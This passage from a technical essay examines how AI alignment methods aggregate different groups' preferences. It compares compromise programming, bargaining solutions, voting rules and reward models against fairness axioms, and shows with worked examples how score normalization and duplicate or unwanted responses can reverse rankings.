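Brodkey and colleagues instead let an assistant that knows something about its users respond differently to different groups. Their method learns a lottery over responses for each group. Because a user may belong to several groups, it gives each user a weighted mixture of their groups' lotteries. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, the method achieves the NLHF distortion bound for every group simultaneously, given enough data.

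They tested it on the coffee ratings of 3,369 people, with six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise. The algorithms saw one simulated comparison per person, and the researchers used other people's ratings to measure satisfaction. Its distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary NLHF. Serving the four coffees at random scored 1.12, so NLHF left its worst-served group worse off than random serving did. NLHF raised average satisfaction across the whole population but lowered it in several groups.

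## Which fairness and consistency axioms do these methods satisfy?

The coffee ratings show how two methods served particular groups, but a developer can't use them to predict how a rule will behave on other inputs. Theorists study this with axioms, conditions that a rule must meet on every possible input. Some axioms prevent obvious mistakes, such as choosing a response when everyone prefers another. Sometimes only one rule satisfies a few axioms together, so anyone who rejects that rule must reject at least one of the axioms.

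### Six axioms for straight-line distance

Voorneveld and van den Nouweland proved in 2000 that compromise programming with p = 2 and unnormalized scores is the only method that meets six particular axioms. The theorem covers every set of available scores that is convex, bounded and includes its own edges. The scores of three separate responses don't form a convex set, but the expected scores of all policies that can randomize among them do. With the normalized regrets of the grieving user's three groups, the policy closest to the ideal gives response B 69% of the time and response A 31%. Its distance from the ideal is 0.786, compared with 0.835 for always giving B.

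The axioms are:

- Pareto optimality: the rule always picks a Pareto-optimal option.
- Symmetry: if the set of available scores stays the same when the groups trade places, every group gets the same score.
- Translation invariance: if a group adds a constant to all its scores, the choice doesn't change.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear, but the chosen option and the ideal point stay the same, the choice doesn't change.
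- Projection: if every Pareto-optimal option gives a group the same score, the rule can ignore that group and choose for the others.
- Scaling: if the groups in a certain symmetric problem multiply their scores by different constants, their losses change in a fixed proportion, described below.

The proof starts from y, the option closest to the ideal, and shows that any rule satisfying the axioms must choose it. If the ideal is available, Pareto optimality is enough. Otherwise, a sphere centered on the ideal just touches the set of available scores at y. Because the set is convex, a flat surface through y separates it from the sphere. The proof then enlarges the set to a box with the corner nearest the ideal cut off along that surface, without moving the ideal point.

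Multiplying each group's scores by a suitable constant makes the sliced box symmetric. Symmetry and Pareto optimality then require equal losses for all groups. Undoing the multiplication changes those losses as the scaling axiom specifies, and the result is y. Shrinking the box back to the original set keeps y available and leaves the ideal unchanged, so independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the rule to keep choosing y. If y gives some groups their best possible scores, projection removes those groups before the argument begins.

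*Axiomatizations of the Euclidean compromise solution* (Voorneveld, van den Nouweland and McLean, 2011) gives several alternative characterizations of this solution based on consistency properties, which relate the choice for all the criteria to the choice for some of them.

Rubinstein and Zhou (1999), in *Choice problems with a 'reference' point*, needed only two axioms because they took the reference point as given instead of computing it from the options. The first is independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the second is a stronger symmetry axiom, which requires that if the options are symmetric around any line through the reference point, the choice lies on that line. Their examples are a project whose agreed location turns out to be unavailable and a theory that conflicts with new evidence. In both cases, the aim is to change the original choice as little as possible.

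William Thomson notes in the survey *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (2022) that this rule is unsuitable for utilities because it treats all directions alike. With a target of 7, for example, it would count a score of 9 as no better than a score of 5. The rule makes more sense for positions, such as the preferred length of a reply.

Rubinstein and Zhou also found a limit on making such changes in stages. If a developer moves a default setting to the nearest one that a first policy allows, and then to the nearest one that a second policy allows, she may not end up at the nearest setting that both allow. They proved that no rule can always avoid this if the settings vary in two or more dimensions.

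### What the scaling axiom does

Many compromise rules meet the first five axioms, and adding the scaling axiom leaves only p = 2. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) illustrates this axiom's effect with an example in which the European Union and a country that wants to join it negotiate a tariff t between 0 and 1. The Union's payoff is 1 − t and the country's is t, so each would ideally get 1. The option closest to that ideal is t = 0.5, which leaves each 0.5 short.

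Now suppose the Union reports its payoff on a scale twice as large, as 2(1 − t). Its ideal becomes 2, and its reported loss from a tariff of t becomes 2t. The squared distance is (2t)² + (1 − t)², which is smallest at t = 0.2. The Union's reported loss is then 0.4, half the country's loss of 0.8. In the original units, the Union's loss is 0.2, a quarter of the country's. In general, multiplying one side's scale by k divides the ratio of its loss to the other side's by k in reported units and by k² in original units.

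Other values of p respond differently to the same doubling:

| p | Tariff | Union's loss, original units | Country's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| infinity | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The scaling axiom simply requires the pattern in the second row. One could write a similar axiom for p = 3 with a different ratio, so the theorem gives little independent support for p = 2. It does show that, with straight-line distance on raw scores, if two groups of annotators have opposite preferences and one uses a range twice as wide, that group bears a quarter of the other's loss. This could be fair if the wider range reflects stronger feelings, but not if it only reflects a habit in how the group uses the scale.

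Min-max normalization cancels the doubling and returns the tariff to 0.5, so the normalized method breaks the scaling axiom. It also breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives, because removing the option that set a group's worst score changes that group's unit even if the ideal point stays the same. Independence still holds if both the best and the worst scores stay the same.

### Bargaining rules that ignore units

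Two well-known bargaining rules leave the tariff at 0.5 however the two sides scale their payoffs. Both measure gains from a disagreement point, which is what everyone gets if the talks fail. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains. Doubling one party's payoffs doubles this product for every option, so the best option stays the same. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives every party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and rescaling a party's payoffs doesn't change that fraction.

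Voorneveld and van den Nouweland describe compromise programming as working down from an ideal that nobody can reach, and bargaining as working up from an outcome that nobody wants. If the anti-ideal serves as the disagreement point, a party's fraction of its largest gain is 1 minus its normalized regret, so maximizing the smallest fraction, as Kalai and Smorodinsky do, is the same as compromise programming with min-max normalization, equal weights and p = infinity. Pfingsten and Wagener's *Bargaining solutions as social compromises* shows that many other bargaining solutions also minimize or maximize some distance from a reference point.

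A method that ignores units can still be affected by other differences in how people use a scale. If the country's payoff is the square root of t instead of t, its scores bunch together near the top. According to Kıbrıs, the Nash solution then lowers the tariff from 0.5 to 0.33, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution lowers it to 0.38. With p = 2, the option closest to the ideal is 0.35. All three favour the Union, because the country gets most of its satisfaction from the first small increases in the tariff.

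Both bargaining solutions satisfy Pareto optimality, symmetry and invariance to units, and Kıbrıs gives short proofs that these three axioms nearly determine each solution. Nash's solution is the only one that satisfies these axioms and also keeps the same choice whenever other options disappear, even if the ideal point changes. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected to this last requirement because the lost options might all have favoured one party, which could be a reason to adjust the agreement. Compromise programming makes such an adjustment by moving the ideal point.

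Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's requirement with individual monotonicity. Under this axiom, a party shouldn't end up worse off when new options become available and nobody else's best possible payoff changes. Kıbrıs lists it among the properties of Yu's distance rules, but a simple example contradicts this for p = 2. Suppose two groups can have scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) or (9, 9), or any mixture of these. The closest choice to the ideal of (10, 10) is (9, 9), at a distance of 1.41. If (9.5, 8.8) becomes available, it is closer, at 1.30. The second group then loses 0.2 points, although neither group's best score has changed. A utilitarian would welcome the switch because the total score rises, but the second group could fairly object that having more options left it worse off.

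Nash's solution looks attractive for combining annotators' scores because it satisfies many axioms, but it needs a disagreement point. Kıbrıs stresses that each negotiator can cause disagreement alone by rejecting a proposal. Annotators cannot do this. A developer could use the original model's response, a refusal to answer or each group's worst score in place of the disagreement point, and that choice would affect the result much as the choice of targets does in goal programming.

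### Arrow's theorem and majorities

For three or more options, Arrow's theorem rules out any method of combining rankings that handles every set of rankings, respects unanimous preferences, ranks each pair of options using only people's rankings of that pair, and doesn't make one person a dictator. The condition about pairs is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The theorem on straight-line distance uses the same name for a different axiom, which concerns only the chosen option when others are removed.

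Scores contain more information than rankings, which makes it possible to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. A plain sum of raw scores meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for scores. For the grieving user, A's total of 20 beats B's total of 18 whatever other responses are available. But summing relies on the strong assumption that one group's point is worth the same as another's. If group 3 doubled its scores, the totals would be 21 for A, 24 for B and 25 for C, so C would win instead of A.

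Min-max normalization avoids that dependence on units but violates the condition about pairs. With p = 2, B ranks ahead of A when C is available and behind A when C isn't. Sen's result about comparisons between people means that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable.

Compromise rules can also reject a Condorcet winner, as compromise programming does when it picks B over A with p = 2, even though two of the three groups prefer A. This can happen with much larger majorities. Suppose instead that 90% of people have a normalized regret of 0 for A and 0.2 for B, and the other 10% have a regret of 1 for A and 0.2 for B. A third response has a regret of 1 for the large group and 0 for the small group. With p = 2 and equal weight for each person, the average squared regret is 0.10 for A and 0.04 for B, so B wins.

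With p = 1, A would win, because its average regret is 0.10 and B's is 0.20. Squaring the regrets therefore selects B even though the majority prefers A and A has the lower total regret. Someone who thinks that one person's large loss is worse than several people's small losses will accept this. But the argument relies on comparing losses across people, and a majority that doubts the comparison can reasonably object that a vote would have chosen A.

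### Voting rules that minimize a distance

Voting and distance methods overlap, because some voting rules can be described as looking for the nearest election in which people agree. *Distance rationalization of anonymous and homogeneous voting rules* (Hadjibeyli and Wilson, 2016) gives the general recipe, which is to choose a set of elections that count as consensus and a way to measure the distance between elections, then give every other election the result of the closest consensus. A voting rule that can be built this way is called distance rationalizable.

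The Kemeny rule finds the closest election in which everyone has the same ranking. Distance is the number of swaps of neighbouring options needed to turn people's rankings into that shared one. For the grieving user, the shared ranking is A, B, C. Groups 1 and 2 already have it, and group 3 needs three swaps.

*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives a similar account of the Borda count. Here a consensus requires only that everyone agree on the winner. The table shows how many swaps each group would need to put each response first:

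| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Response B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Response C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A wins the Borda count because it needs the fewest swaps in total. B would win if the rule instead minimized the largest number of swaps for any group. So Borda and a rule that protects the worst-off group disagree because they combine distances differently, just as p = 1 and p = infinity do.

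A voting rule isn't fair just because it can be described as minimizing the distance to a consensus. *Rationalizations of Condorcet-Consistent Rules via Distances of Hamming Type* (2010) cites a proof that every voting rule can be described this way if one allows unnatural distances or unnatural kinds of consensus. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) likewise describes a distance that would work for almost any rule. A developer still has to explain why her distance measures something that matters to people.

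### When a reward model reverses a unanimous preference

A reward model that can give each response any score respects unanimity, because it ranks responses as Borda does. Real reward models have to score responses they have never seen, so they compute rewards from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that these models can violate unanimity when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. The result covers the usual logistic loss and a broad class of other convex losses, and it holds even when every annotator has compared every pair of responses.

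Hollender and Kraiczy, in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, construct a simpler example that shows why. Here is a version with numbers. A single annotator's score for a response is half its warmth plus its accuracy:

| | Warmth | Accuracy | Annotator's score | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | about 1 |
| Response Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Response Z | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | about −0.01 |

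The annotator slightly prefers Z to Y. Suppose the reward model has one weight for warmth and one for accuracy, and the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve X, whose advantage is almost entirely its warmth. Training therefore puts nearly all the weight on warmth, and the learned reward ranks Y above Z.

When annotators disagree, the weights stay small even without such a limit. If some people prefer X to Y and others prefer Y to X, a large gap between the rewards for X and Y increases the loss on one group's comparisons. Comparisons that are common or involve large differences have the most influence on the weights, so a small difference that everyone sees the same way can be outweighed.

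Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree. Their example uses more responses as the degree rises, with 8 for degree 2 and 14 for degree 3. They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. These are worst-case results and don't show how often a large reward model makes this mistake.

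Unanimity is also rare among thousands of annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the axiom more relevant when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A violation then means a response can get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

Taking a majority vote on each pair before training doesn't fix the problem. Ge and colleagues show that any rule that uses only majority preferences and must produce a reward of this linear form violates unanimity in some cases. Their alternative, based on Copeland's rule, explicitly protects unanimous preferences. It also reproduces the majority's ranking whenever such a ranking exists and a linear reward can express it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines what is lost by imposing both requirements.

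Hollender and Kraiczy instead keep ordinary training and change the data. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward satisfies unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the two responses in each comparison always differ by the same amount. The reward can still contradict the majority's ranking. Real comparison data won't be that even, but the result suggests that developers could reduce unanimity violations by collecting or reweighting comparisons more carefully.

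Compromise programming with a finite p doesn't make this mistake if people score the responses directly. But if the columns contain the outputs of separate reward models, the compromise is guaranteed to be Pareto optimal only with respect to those outputs. Each model could reverse a preference that its whole group shares, and the compromise would then not be Pareto optimal for the people.

### What duplicates change

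Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, and adding another copy gives no new information about what people want. An exact copy doesn't affect compromise programming with min-max normalization, because the best and worst scores in each column stay the same. A near-copy has little effect, because its scores are close to the original's and can move the best and worst scores only slightly.

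TOPSIS with vector normalization is much more sensitive. One exact copy of A reverses its whole ranking for the grieving user:

| | Closeness before | Closeness after copying A |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.529 | 0.464 |
| Response B | 0.525 | 0.532 |
| Response C | 0.471 | 0.536 |

Groups 1 and 2 gave A high scores, so the copy of A makes their columns much longer. Group 3 gave A only 1 point, so its column hardly changes. Because TOPSIS divides each column by its length, the copy reduces the influence of the two groups that like A, and A falls from first place to last. This is another strong reason not to use vector normalization.

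In VIKOR, copying a response doesn't change any response's Q, but it reduces the lead that a sole winner needs. It takes two copies of C to remove A from the set that VIKOR returns. If B is copied, however, the copy ties with the original, so VIKOR can no longer return a single response.

Adding near-copies of an option can change the winner of a Borda count. Suppose a developer adds a slightly worse version of B that every group ranks just below the original. A and B then tie with 6 points each. With a second such version, B wins 9 to 8. Standard reward models follow Borda, so they have the same weakness. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proved that a near-duplicate can substantially change the rewards these models learn.

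They illustrated the problem by using GPT-4o mini to write descriptions of Paris and to simulate three types of annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons gave its highest average reward to descriptions that focused on romance. When the researchers added near-copies and retrained it, descriptions that focused on art got the highest average reward. The annotators were simulated and the researchers chose what to copy, so the test shows that the effect can occur in a neural network but not how common it is.

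Their solution weights each response by the share of possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. Near-copies mostly split one share. In the Paris test, this weighting kept the average rewards for the three topics roughly the same after copying. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on how the developer measures closeness, so someone still has to decide when two differently worded answers count as the same.

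### Comparing the rules

The table at the end compares the rules on five axioms. All the vote-based rules except the linear reward model respect unanimity. Under Copeland, if everyone prefers response A to response B, then A wins every majority vote that B wins, and also wins the vote against B. In the same case, a maximal lottery never uses B, because replacing B with A would produce a lottery that beats it. TOPSIS also respects unanimity, because an improvement for any group moves a response closer to the ideal and further from the anti-ideal.

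VIKOR's top-ranked response is Pareto optimal if v is above 0, but the set it returns may include responses that are not. If the developer adds the response that scores 6, 7 and 6, that response ranks first with a Q of 0.139. VIKOR still returns B, although B is worse than the added response for group 2 and no better for anyone.

Rules that use only rankings are unaffected by units, since multiplying all of a group's scores by a positive number doesn't change their order. The same is true of reward models if people always choose the response they score higher. Goal programming depends on units unless the analyst divides each shortfall by its target, because doubling both a group's scores and its target also doubles its shortfalls.

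None of the score-based rules always picks a Condorcet winner. If the disagreement point is each group's worst score, the product of the gains is 60 for B and 0 for A and C, so the Nash solution picks B instead of A. TOPSIS ranks C first when a copy of A is added, although A still beats C in a vote.

The last column shows whether the winner stays the same when other options are removed. Goal programming and the Nash solution pass if the targets and the disagreement point are fixed, because each option's result then doesn't depend on the others. A maximal lottery passes because removing unused responses can't create a lottery that beats it. VIKOR fails even if every group's best and worst scores stay the same. For example, with v = 0.75, removing a fourth response that gives every group its worst score changes the leader from B to A.

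Copeland fails this test and the one for duplicates. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three tie, but adding a copy of B breaks the tie by giving A a second win. Removing both versions of B then leaves only A and C, and C beats A. The linear reward model shares all of Borda's failures, because with a separate feature for each response it can give each one any reward.

Maximal lotteries meet all five axioms, but none of the five requires a rule to consider how strongly people feel.

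| Rule | Pareto optimal | Ignores units | Picks any Condorcet winner | Ignores exact copies | Keeps its winner when others disappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise programming, raw scores, p = 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes | If the best scores stay the same |
| Compromise programming, min-max, finite p | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | If the best and worst scores stay the same |
| Compromise programming, min-max, p = infinity | Weakly | Yes | No | Yes | If the best and worst scores stay the same |
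| TOPSIS, vector normalization | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| VIKOR, v between 0 and 1 | Leader only | Yes | No | Leader only | No |
| Weighted goal programming, fixed targets | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nash solution, fixed disagreement point | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Borda count and unrestricted reward model | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Linear reward model | No | Yes | No | No | No |
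| Copeland | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maximal lottery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

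## How much does the result depend on how scores are scaled?

Maximal lotteries avoid the question of scaling because they ignore how strongly people feel. Distance methods have to normalize the scores, which sets how much one group's point counts relative to another's, and therefore how much influence each group has. Normalization can also make a response win or lose because of another response that nobody would choose.

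### Four ways to set a unit

Four formulas are common. Each one uses a single group's scores for all the available responses:

| Normalization | Formula | What it makes equal across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | (x − min) / (max − min) | Distance from worst to best |
| Vector | x / √(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_J²) | Length of the column |
| Sum | x / (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_J) | Total number of points |
| Z-score | (x − mean) / standard deviation | Spread around the mean |

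Regrets are differences between scores, so only the divisor affects them. The divisor acts as the group's unit, and a larger one makes each of the group's points count less. The choice of unit makes little difference for the grieving user's three responses. With p = 1, A ranks first, B second and C third under all four units.

Min-max normalization gives everyone the same range, and its main attraction is that nobody gains influence by using bigger numbers. Adding up the resulting scores is relative utilitarianism, a theory of social welfare that the economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived in 1999 from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. Compromise programming with p = 1, min-max normalization and equal weights ranks responses the same way. The old objection about the modest eater and the lover of caviar applies in full, since both get a range of 1.

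Another objection is that min-max normalization sets each person's unit using only their highest and lowest scores. Suppose there are 100 responses. One person finds 50 good and 50 bad, while another finds 99 good and one bad. Normalization makes the difference between good and bad equal to 1 for both people. But the first person prefers one response to the other in 2,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs, and the second does in only 99, so the first has far more say overall.

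The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord argue that dividing by the standard deviation instead is a better way to give everyone an equal say. Their argument also covers moral theories, which someone unsure about ethics may need to weigh against each other. Dividing this way gives everyone's scores the same variance, so the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn responses is the same for everybody. The person with the even split has a standard deviation of 0.5, so their good and bad responses end up 2 units apart. The objector's standard deviation is about 0.1, so their one bad response ends up about 10 units below the rest.

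A single objector can then outweigh five people who hold the opposite view of that response but also care about many other responses. This seems right if the objector really has nothing else at stake, but wrong if the objection is a whim. Unlike the unit in min-max normalization, this unit also depends on how often each kind of response appears. If the language model produced 98 more copies of the bad response, the objector's scores would be evenly split too, and the gap would shrink from 10 units to 2.

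Vector and sum normalization both need a meaningful zero. Sum normalization is natural if each person receives the same number of points to divide among the responses. With ordinary ratings, it penalizes people who are easily pleased. If group 1 added 10 points to each of its scores, its total would rise from 18 to 48, and each of its regrets would shrink by more than 60%. Vector normalization has the same weakness, which is why one extra point from group 1 changed the TOPSIS winner.

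### A response that nobody wants

Suppose now that ratings can run from −10 to 10, and that the language model also produces response D, a crude joke about the user's loss. Groups 1 and 2 give it −10. Group 3 gives it 1, the same as it gave A. No group prefers D to any of the other responses, so one might expect it to make no difference to their order. With min-max normalization, it does:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Total regret with D | Total regret without D |
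|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Response B | 0.2 | 0.158 | 0.444 | 0.802 | 1.444 |
| Response C | 0.4 | 0.316 | 0 | 0.716 | 2 |
| Response D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | |

The order has reversed from A, B, C to C, B, A. C also wins narrowly with p = 2 and wins with p = infinity. TOPSIS with min-max normalization now ranks C first, with a closeness of 0.726 against 0.715 for B and 0.586 for A. VIKOR now returns C and B instead of B and A. The Borda count still ranks them A, B, C.

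No group has changed its scores for A, B or C, but groups 1 and 2 dislike D so much that their ranges have grown from 8 and 6 points to 20 and 19, while group 3's range is still 9. The gap between A and C used to fill group 1's whole scale and now fills two fifths of it. Groups 1 and 2 have therefore lost influence over the responses that a developer might actually send.

The winner depends on how low groups 1 and 2 score D. If both score it at −3 or higher, A keeps its lead with p = 1. B wins if they score it between about −3 and −6, and C wins if they score it below that.

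The four units react to D differently. This table shows how much one of group 3's points is worth relative to one of group 1's:

| Normalization | Before D | After D | Winner after D (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0.89 | 2.22 | C |
| Vector | 1.01 | 1.32 | A |
| Sum | 1.06 | 0.44 | A |
| Z-score | 0.89 | 1.98 | C |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives almost the same reversal as min-max normalization. Vector normalization happens to keep A first here, but an exact copy of A overturned the TOPSIS ranking it gave earlier, and adding D makes B the TOPSIS winner. Sum normalization moves the result in the opposite direction because a group that scores D negatively has a smaller total, so its other scores count for more. If a group's scores added up to zero, the formula would divide by zero.

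### Can a reversal be reasonable?

Researchers first noticed rank reversal in the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), Thomas Saaty's method of ranking options by comparing them in pairs. Adding copies or near-copies of an option could reorder the others. *Modelos de Decisión Multi-Criterio en Entornos con Incertidumbre* (Ceballos Martín, 2016) recounts the long controversy that followed. Some researchers blamed normalization and showed that AHP behaves well without it. Saaty and Sagir replied that people never judge options in isolation, so reversals arise naturally, although they may sometimes be unwelcome.

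A new option can also carry information about the existing ones. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, a customer in an unfamiliar restaurant prefers salmon to steak until he learns that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs. He takes this as a sign of a good cook and orders the steak. His reversal is sensible, but it happened because his opinion of the steak improved. A decision matrix would record this as a higher score for the steak, and any method would take the change into account. By contrast, the three groups' scores for A, B and C did not change when D was added.

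The best defence of the reversal is that adding D gives information about the groups' units. Before D appeared, the 8 points between A and C were the largest difference group 1 had expressed. With D included, they look small compared with group 1's full range. A relative utilitarian who thinks everyone's full range should count equally has therefore learned that C is less of a sacrifice for group 1 than it seemed.

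This is a serious argument, but it doesn't justify rescaling scores based only on the responses being compared. If D is evidence about how group 1 uses the scale, it is still evidence after the developer deletes D, but min-max normalization then ignores it and A returns to first place. Someone who accepts the argument should measure each group's range once, on a broad set of responses, and keep it fixed. The argument also assumes that the points have no common meaning. If the groups understood from the start that −10 was for the worst response imaginable, we learn little from D about their units.

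Dhillon and Mertens's axioms also allow the reversal. Their independence condition requires the ranking to stay the same only when the added option is redundant. An option is redundant if there is a lottery over the existing options that everyone considers equally good. Groups 1 and 2 consider D worse than any lottery over A, B and C, so it is not redundant.

### How often do rankings reverse?

We can't judge how common the problem is from an example built to produce it. Ceballos Martín generated 2,800 random decision problems with between 3 and 100 options and between 5 and 20 criteria. She ranked the options with several methods, including two versions of TOPSIS and three settings of VIKOR. She then added two artificial options to each problem, one scoring 100 on every criterion and one scoring 1, and ranked the options again to check whether the original ones kept their order. For a method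 that uses min-max normalization, the two additions replace the observed range of every criterion with the full range from 1 to 100. The test therefore measures how much a ranking depends on which options are present.

VIKOR failed before the test could begin in 636 of the 2,800 problems (23%), both with v = 0 and with v = 0.5. With equal weights, the division by zero that stops VIKOR with two responses also occurs with more options if each one is the worst on some criterion. This happened in every problem with 3 options and 20 criteria, and never with 15 or more options. A developer is likely to have a few candidate responses and many groups of people, which are the conditions that make this failure common.

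*Rank Reversal and the VIKOR Method*, which also uses random problems, reports that reversals do occur in VIKOR and depend strongly on v. The number of options had more influence than the number of criteria. This may be because a new option has less room to stretch the range of scores when there are already many options. If scores are spread evenly over a scale, the range of 3 scores covers half the scale on average, while the range of 50 covers 96%. The study also found that a reversal may leave the top option in place. Such a reversal would matter little to a developer who sends only one response.

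The rank of the deleted option also matters. Jiang, Liao and De Baets (2024), in *A simulation study on the probabilities of rank reversal*, simulated thirty versions of twelve methods. For methods that start from scores on each criterion, deleting the first- or last-ranked option caused more reversals than deleting one from the middle. Options at either end of a ranking are more likely to have the best or worst score on a criterion. This is a problem for language models because developers often filter out the worst responses. In the grieving user's case with p = 1, a developer will choose A if they remove D before normalizing, but C if they remove it afterwards.

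*On rank reversal in decision analysis* (2009) shows that rank reversals occur in the Borda count and simple weighted sums as well as in TOPSIS. Adding D didn't change the Borda result because every group ranked D last or tied for last, but adding near-copies of B could change the winner.

Tests on random problems probably understate how much the choice of normalization matters when people give the scores. Ceballos Martín compared two versions of TOPSIS, one using vector normalization and one dividing each column by its maximum. On 25,200 problems with imprecise scores, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.93, and she concluded that normalization has little influence on TOPSIS. But when the random scores for every criterion come from the same scale, the columns already have similar averages and spreads, so normalization has little to correct. Human raters differ in how generous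 they are and how much of a scale they use. They may also share a strong dislike of a particular response, as groups 1 and 2 do, whereas independent random scores rarely put one option far below the others on several criteria at once.

Weights can also make the result unstable. Two of the three weighting schemes that Gjorgjevikj and colleagues used to compare text models compute the weights from the scores themselves, so adding a model can change both the units and the weights. One of them, CRITIC, gives more weight to a column that varies a lot and correlates poorly with the others. This may help avoid redundancy when the columns are datasets, but if they were groups of people, CRITIC would give more weight to a group for disagreeing with the others.

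### Fixing the scale in advance

Costa, Lima and colleagues (2026), in *TOPSIS-RAD*, cite a trend analysis by Bitong Li and Ali Abbas, published this year in the *Journal of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, as evidence that methods prone to rank reversal remain widely used. They say rank reversal happens in TOPSIS because both the normalization and the reference points depend on which options are present. Most of the remedies they review set one or both in advance. One proposal adds a fictitious best option and a fictitious worst option to every problem. Another uses the limits of each criterion's scale, so that on a scale from −10 to 10, −10 always becomes 0 and 10 always becomes 1.

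With every range fixed at 20 points, the total regrets in compromise programming are 0.45 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.70 for C, with or without D. TOPSIS needs a fixed anti-ideal point as well as fixed ranges. If the anti-ideal point still comes from the available responses, A leads B by 0.526 to 0.525 without D, but B leads A by 0.784 to 0.754 with D.

VIKOR also rescales S and R by their ranges across the options. With fixed ranges for the scores and v = 0.5, it ranks the responses B, A, C whether or not D is present. But adding D widens the ranges of S and R and lowers the required lead from 1/2 to 1/3, and the set that VIKOR returns grows from B and A to B, A and C. Ceballos Martín proposes a fix for VIKOR modelled on one for TOPSIS.

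Fixed bounds stop the reversals, but someone has to choose them, and in TOPSIS this choice can determine the winner. For example, if the bounds also serve as the ideal and anti-ideal points, A beats B by 0.571 to 0.556 on a scale from 1 to 10, but the same underlying scores put B ahead by 0.800 to 0.766 on a scale from −10 to 10. Costa and colleagues point out that many criteria have no known limits, and that when a new option falls outside the bounds, the analyst must either discard it or move the bounds and risk another reversal. Limits that are too wide can also distort distances. They give the example of a grading scale from 0 to 100 on which actual grades run from 15 to 40 and a 35 counts as high.

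Using the same bounds for every group of people has the same effect as not normalizing, because it divides every group's regrets by the same number. A group that uses a wider part of the scale then regains the extra influence that the European Union had in the tariff example.

A developer could avoid this by fixing a separate range for each group. Every group would rate the same broad collection of reference responses once, and its best and worst scores would set its unit from then on. Neither new responses nor a habit of using small numbers would then change a group's influence. But the result would depend heavily on the collection. If it consisted of A, B, C and D, then C would win every comparison of A, B and C with p = 1, whereas A would win if the collection left out D. A reasonable collection would resemble the responses users are likely to encounter and exclude rare, outrageous ones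 that nobody would send.

### Desired levels and vetoes

TOPSIS-RAD, the method that Costa and colleagues propose, replaces the ideal and anti-ideal points with levels that the decision maker chooses. It first removes any option that falls below a veto level on some criterion. It then lowers every score above the desired level to that level, and computes

normalized score = (capped score − veto level) / (desired level − veto level).

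The remaining steps are the same as in ordinary TOPSIS. For every criterion where higher is better, the reference values before weighting are 1 and 0. With a veto level of 4 and a desired level of 7 for every group, the grieving user would get B, because A, C and D each score below 4 with at least one group.

Costa and colleagues compared TOPSIS with TOPSIS-RAD on ten invented options with four criteria. When they used TOPSIS with min-max normalization, adding an eleventh option that ranked last moved the third-placed option up to first and the sixth-placed one down to ninth. They describe the added option as worse than all the others, although it beats one of them on two criteria. Under TOPSIS-RAD, the same addition did not change the closeness score of any existing option.

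The rankings still depended heavily on the chosen levels. With the desired level at 80 on every criterion, one option ranked second under one set of veto levels and ninth under another, even though it passed both. Veto levels exclude options, but they also set the bottom of each scale. Costa and colleagues consider this intended behaviour, because the decision maker's standards should determine the result. That is fair when one person is deciding for herself, but if the criteria represent groups of people, a developer could change the winner by adjusting a veto that excludes no options, and the groups might never notice.

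Capping scores also means that responses that reach every target tie again, as they do in goal programming. Costa and colleagues leave extending the method to several decision makers with different levels for future work.

### Scores from reward models

Ratings come with a printed scale, but rewards from a reward model don't. A Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences between rewards, so it fits the data equally well if 100 is added to every reward. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, which rules out vector and sum normalization. Rewards also usually have no upper or lower limit, so a response unlike anything in the training data can get an extreme score and stretch a group's range, much as D did.

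The range of a group's rewards also depends on which responses are sampled and how many. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the range averages 2.06 standard deviations for four responses and 3.53 for sixteen. With four responses, the range typically differs from its average by about 43%. Applying min-max normalization to each prompt separately therefore changes the groups' relative influence from prompt to prompt, for reasons unrelated to what the groups want.

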